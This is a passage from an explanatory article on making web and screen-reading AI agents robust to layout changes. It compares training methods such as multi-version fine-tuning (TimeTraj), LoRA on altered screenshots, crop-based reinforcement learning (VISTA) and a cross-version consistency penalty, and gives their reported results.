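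A new position does not help if the action itself has become wrong, as with the lamp that now costs $65. Jiang and colleagues suggested in 2026 that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to an action. The agent would submit its click on the floor lamp's button with the price it had seen, $55, and the browser would carry out the click only if the page still showed that price. Browsers had no such feature at the time.

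## Can training make a model robust to structural change?

Monitors and updated coordinates protect an agent without changing its model. The alternative is to train the model on many versions of the same page, so that it learns which differences to ignore. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Training a robot in a simulator is cheap, but a simulator never looks or behaves quite like a real workshop. Engineers therefore vary textures, lighting, friction and sensor noise at random, hoping that the real workshop will fall within the range covered in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes variants that widen this range as the robot improves.

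For the lamp page, a program could add wrappers, shuffle the cards and change the theme before each training example. It would also have to update the correct answer, because the floor lamp's button may have a new number. Let $e$ be the correct element, $T$ a random edit and $q$ the instruction. With $\tau_T(e)$ again standing for the counterpart of $e$ on the edited page, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[-\log \pi_\theta\big(\tau_T(e) \mid s(T(p)),\, q\big)\big].$$

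Training on a page that never changes does not favour the rule "click the floor lamp's button" over "click number 9", because both give the same result. Varying the page during training favours the floor lamp rule, because "click number 9" fails when the page changes.

### One design or several

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* shows that a fine-tuned model can depend heavily on the command names used in its training. AgentLM-14B, which was fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original command names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. Fine-tuning doesn't explain all of this drop. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, barely changed with synonyms (36.2 to 34.2) but fell to 1.3 with meaningless names. Testing Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, fine-tuning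 raised its success rate from 46% to 51% with the original names but lowered it from 47% to 36.5% with synonyms.

Ishmam and Marino tested the same thing with whole website designs. They fine-tuned models on successful runs by GPT-5 and tested them on new goals in all six versions of their sites. The table shows Qwen-3 4B's success rates in percent.

| Training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
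| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's success rate by one point on that version but lowered it by nine points on version 5. Training on five versions raised its success rate on a sixth version it had not seen from 23.0% to 29.7%.

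However, the models weren't trained on equal amounts of data. With 128 training goals, one version supplies at most 128 runs and five versions supply up to 640, so the last model learned from about five times as many examples. A fairer test would spread 128 runs over the five versions. Ishmam and Marino varied the number of runs in another experiment. As the number of runs grew, success levelled off with data from one version and kept rising with data from all six. But the single-version models learned only actions while the others learned whole responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of richer examples.

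The benefit on the unseen version also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2%, but Qwen-3 4B Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical reason to prefer more versions. Suppose the training data has $k$ versions, drawn at random from all possible designs, with $M$ examples each. Let $\hat L$ be the average loss on the training data, $L$ the expected loss on a new version, $B$ the largest possible loss and $|\Theta|$ the number of possible settings of the model's weights. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

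$$L \le \hat L + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Adding examples of the same design shrinks only the first root, while adding designs shrinks both. The researchers proved this in Lean, but the bound is far too loose to predict a score. For a model with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each and five versions, the last term is over 60,000 times the largest possible loss.

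*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence that variety in training helps. Its system, UI-Simulator, uses GPT-4o mini to generate web pages. Given a page and an action, the model first summarises what should appear next, then drafts the content, then turns the draft into an accessibility tree with coordinates. A second copy of the model explores these pages, and its runs become training data.

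Shuffling the page layouts on WebArena lowered the success rate of an agent trained on the invented pages from 6.28% to 5.54%. The success rate of OS-Genesis, an agent trained on WebArena's own sites, fell from 6.16% to 4.43%. Out of 812 tasks, the first agent completed about 6 fewer and OS-Genesis about 14 fewer. This fits the idea that training on varied pages helps, but the numbers are small and the two agents also differ in how their training runs were collected.

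### TimeTraj

A recorded demonstration is hard to reuse after a redesign, because its clicks refer to elements that may have moved or gone. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, keeps a plan instead of the clicks:

1. Language models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person refines the plan while using one version of the site, adding checkpoints but nothing specific to that design.
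3. GPT-5 carries out the plan on all six versions, writing down its reasoning, plan and notes at each step.
4. A checker marks the final answer, and only the successful runs become training data.

For the floor lamp, the plan might be to find it, check its price, add it to the cart and confirm that it is there. The clicks would differ between a shop with separate product pages and one with tabs, but the plan would stay the same.

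GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts, but in only 60 to 70% in a small trial without human refinement. In a comparison of just 20 goals, refining a plan took 27 seconds per goal, while ordinary annotation took 1 minute 57 seconds.

The smaller models then learned to imitate GPT-5's runs, with accessibility trees as input. Ordinary imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a model to produce only the action $a$, given the history $h$. Ishmam and Marino's version also trains it to produce the reasoning $c$, the plan $p$ and the memory notes $m$:

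$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c, p, m, a \mid h)\big].$$

The notes give the agent a place to keep facts from earlier pages, which it no longer sees.

This table shows the percentage of test goals completed, averaged over all six versions.

| What the model learned | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions, version 6 only | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
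| Actions, all versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and reasoning, all versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Full responses, all versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Training on a variety of versions wasn't enough by itself. Two of the three models did slightly worse when trained on actions from six versions than on actions from one, despite having about six times the data. Results improved when the training data also included the other parts of the response. In a separate test of Qwen-3 4B on version 6, training on actions alone gave 23.3%. Adding only memory notes gave 25.2%, only reasoning 25.9%, and only planning 29.5%, while adding all three gave 38.5%.

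The thinking model never recovered its untrained score. Ishmam and Marino suggest that GPT-5's way of reasoning may not have suited it.

The gains in the last row are for new goals on designs the models had already seen, so they mostly measure competence. Llama could do almost nothing before training. After training, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst versions grew from 4.5 to 5.8 points for Qwen-3 4B, and from 0.6 to 6.8 for Llama.

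More encouragingly, the share of goals that Qwen-3 4B completed in some versions but not others fell from 75% to 64% after training. If the agent were equally likely to complete every goal, the increase in average success would have raised this share to about 94%. The trained agent's successes were therefore more concentrated on the same goals across versions.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Adding version 6 to the training data raised Qwen-3 4B's success on the other five versions by about 6 points, but lowered the thinking model's by about 5. One extra design probably didn't cause both changes, so results may vary by several points between training runs. Ishmam and Marino also chose to train for three passes over the data because this worked best on version 6, where Qwen-3 4B scored 31.4% after one pass, 38.5% after three and 30.1% after five. The main result includes that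 38.5%, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Later training can also undo earlier gains. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B and Llama on version 6 and then on version 1, after which both models did worse on version 6. A likely reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. A company that fine-tunes its agent after each redesign would be wise to keep examples of the old pages in the training data, since many other sites will still look like them.

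### Fine-tuning on altered screenshots

In GUI-Perturbed, Wang and colleagues tried to train away the weaknesses they had found in UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so the method trained only 0.042% of the model's parameters. The training examples were screenshots of saved web pages with the same kinds of edits as in the test. Another model, Holo2-30B-A3B, helped filter out bad examples.

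| Training data | Accuracy on unedited pages | Points lost after zoom, named targets | Points lost after zoom, spatial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500, new themes | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500, smaller text and zoom | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500, all edits | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000, all edits, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000, all edits, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
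| 25,000, ordinary screenshots, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The models trained on zoomed pages lost about as much accuracy after a zoom as the untrained model did. This is the clearest sign that they did not learn to ignore scale.

Wang and colleagues report that all the smaller training sets made the model slightly worse. But each accuracy figure averages 1,560 answers, so a fall from 63.3% to 63.1% is only about three answers. Three passes over 25,000 examples led to a larger drop, of about 30 answers. In one comparison, accuracy for named targets on zoomed pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data did more harm, but one pass over 25,000 examples lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the length of training seems to matter too.

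Training on ordinary screenshots from other datasets didn't help either, which suggests that the edited images weren't the main problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the training recipe and explicitly leave open the possibility that training could fix them.

### Why the two results differ

| | TimeWarp | GUI-Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General language models | A model already trained heavily on screen tasks |
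| Weights trained | All | 0.042% |
| Input | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
| What varied | Whole designs, including the steps a task needs | Zoom, text size, theme and button order |
| What the model learned to produce | Reasoning, plan, notes and action at every step | The action for a single step |
| Examples | 757 complete runs | 6,500 to 25,000 single steps |

Low-rank training probably explains part of the failure. When Ishmam and Marino tried it on Qwen-3 4B with ranks of 4, 8 and 16, it did much worse than training all the weights. The resulting agents finished in fewer steps, partly because they stopped early with wrong answers.

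The training target may matter just as much, since TimeWarp's own models also failed to improve when they learned only actions. The usual imitation loss can also penalize a correct click. If the example gives (450, 400) and the model answers (455, 402), both points may be on the same button, but the loss still counts the different digits as wrong. It also doesn't teach the model what makes that button correct, such as its position below "$55".

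The comparison can't show whether robustness is easier to train with text than with images. Ishmam and Marino trained only text agents, although their set-of-marks agents had the largest gap between versions. A useful next experiment would be to train one vision model on the altered screenshots twice, once using low-rank adaptation and once updating all its weights.

### Rewarding correct clicks

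Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with digits because it can reward any click inside the right element. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with an extra stage of this training. It followed nearly twice as many spatial instructions correctly as UI-TARS-1.5, but it lost almost as large a share of its correct answers when the page was zoomed out.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, added variation to this kind of training. They started from GRPO, a method in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is

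$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With eight answers to one screenshot, this happened in more than 95% of groups.

VISTA instead makes eight crops of the screenshot, each usually 90% of its width and height, and asks for one answer per crop. Every crop contains the target, but at different coordinates. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, a button in the middle of the full screenshot is at (500, 500). In a crop from the top left corner it is at (556, 556), and in one from the bottom right at (444, 444). A model that has memorised a position will therefore get some crops wrong. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers rose to about 20%.

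VISTA also adds the correct answer as an extra example, but only if the model has already got at least one crop right. Without that condition, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on dense professional software, fell from 64.3% to 57.8%.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 54.6% |
| Imitation | 59.8% |
| Imitation with cropped images | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 63.4% |
| GRPO with groups of crops | 64.3% |
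| VISTA | 65.8% |

Switching from imitation to rewards helped more than adding crops to either method, though the crops may have helped more with consistency. When Qiu and colleagues compared nine views of the same screenshots, the flip rate was 17.3% for the original model, 8.3% after GRPO and 5.8% after VISTA. Accuracy on the worst view rose from 71.5% to 87.6% with GRPO and 92.4% with VISTA. But they measured this on 250 of the training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar pages. Cropping also keeps the elements in the same arrangement, so it is a milder test than a redesign.

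### Rewarding the same choice on both pages

A model trained on varied pages can still learn a separate shortcut for each kind of variation and then fail on a new kind. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tried to prevent this by training a model to make equivalent choices on two versions of the same task. Their October 2026 experiments used lists of software tools, but the idea is easy to apply to the lamps.

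Suppose a model has to buy the floor lamp. On the original page, it gives the floor lamp's button a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each. After the cards are shuffled, it gives the floor lamp 50%, the desk lamp 45% and the clip lamp 5%. The program that shuffled the page knows which buttons correspond, so it can compare the probabilities lamp by lamp. If $P'$ is the distribution on the shuffled page and $P$ the one on the original, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

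$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i} P'(i)\log\frac{P'(i)}{P(i)},$$

which is about 0.69 here and would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. Without the ordinary loss, a model that always bought the desk lamp would have no penalty at all.

Tajdini and colleagues replaced the tools' names with neutral ones such as `function_01`, then made a second version of the toolset in which they renamed and reordered the tools and added a worse copy of each. One form of the penalty keeps the model's written reasoning fixed and compares its choices along the way. Another lets the model reason again about each version and compares the average choices, since a new set of tools may require different reasoning.

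Tests of the method on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B used kinds of changes that were absent from training. These changes cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent by nearly 25%, and the method recovered 10.5% without lowering accuracy on the original tools. It also did better than training on the varied tool lists without the penalty, which is direct evidence that comparing versions helps beyond what variety alone provides.

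No published study seems to have used such a penalty to train a web agent on edited pages. Tajdini and colleagues note that the penalty needs only the probabilities of the model's actions and a known match between equivalent actions, and a program that edits a page can supply that match. Pages with shuffled product cards would be a natural place to start, because the penalty would directly discourage position bias. But the training set would have to leave out lists whose order carries information, such as products sorted by sales.
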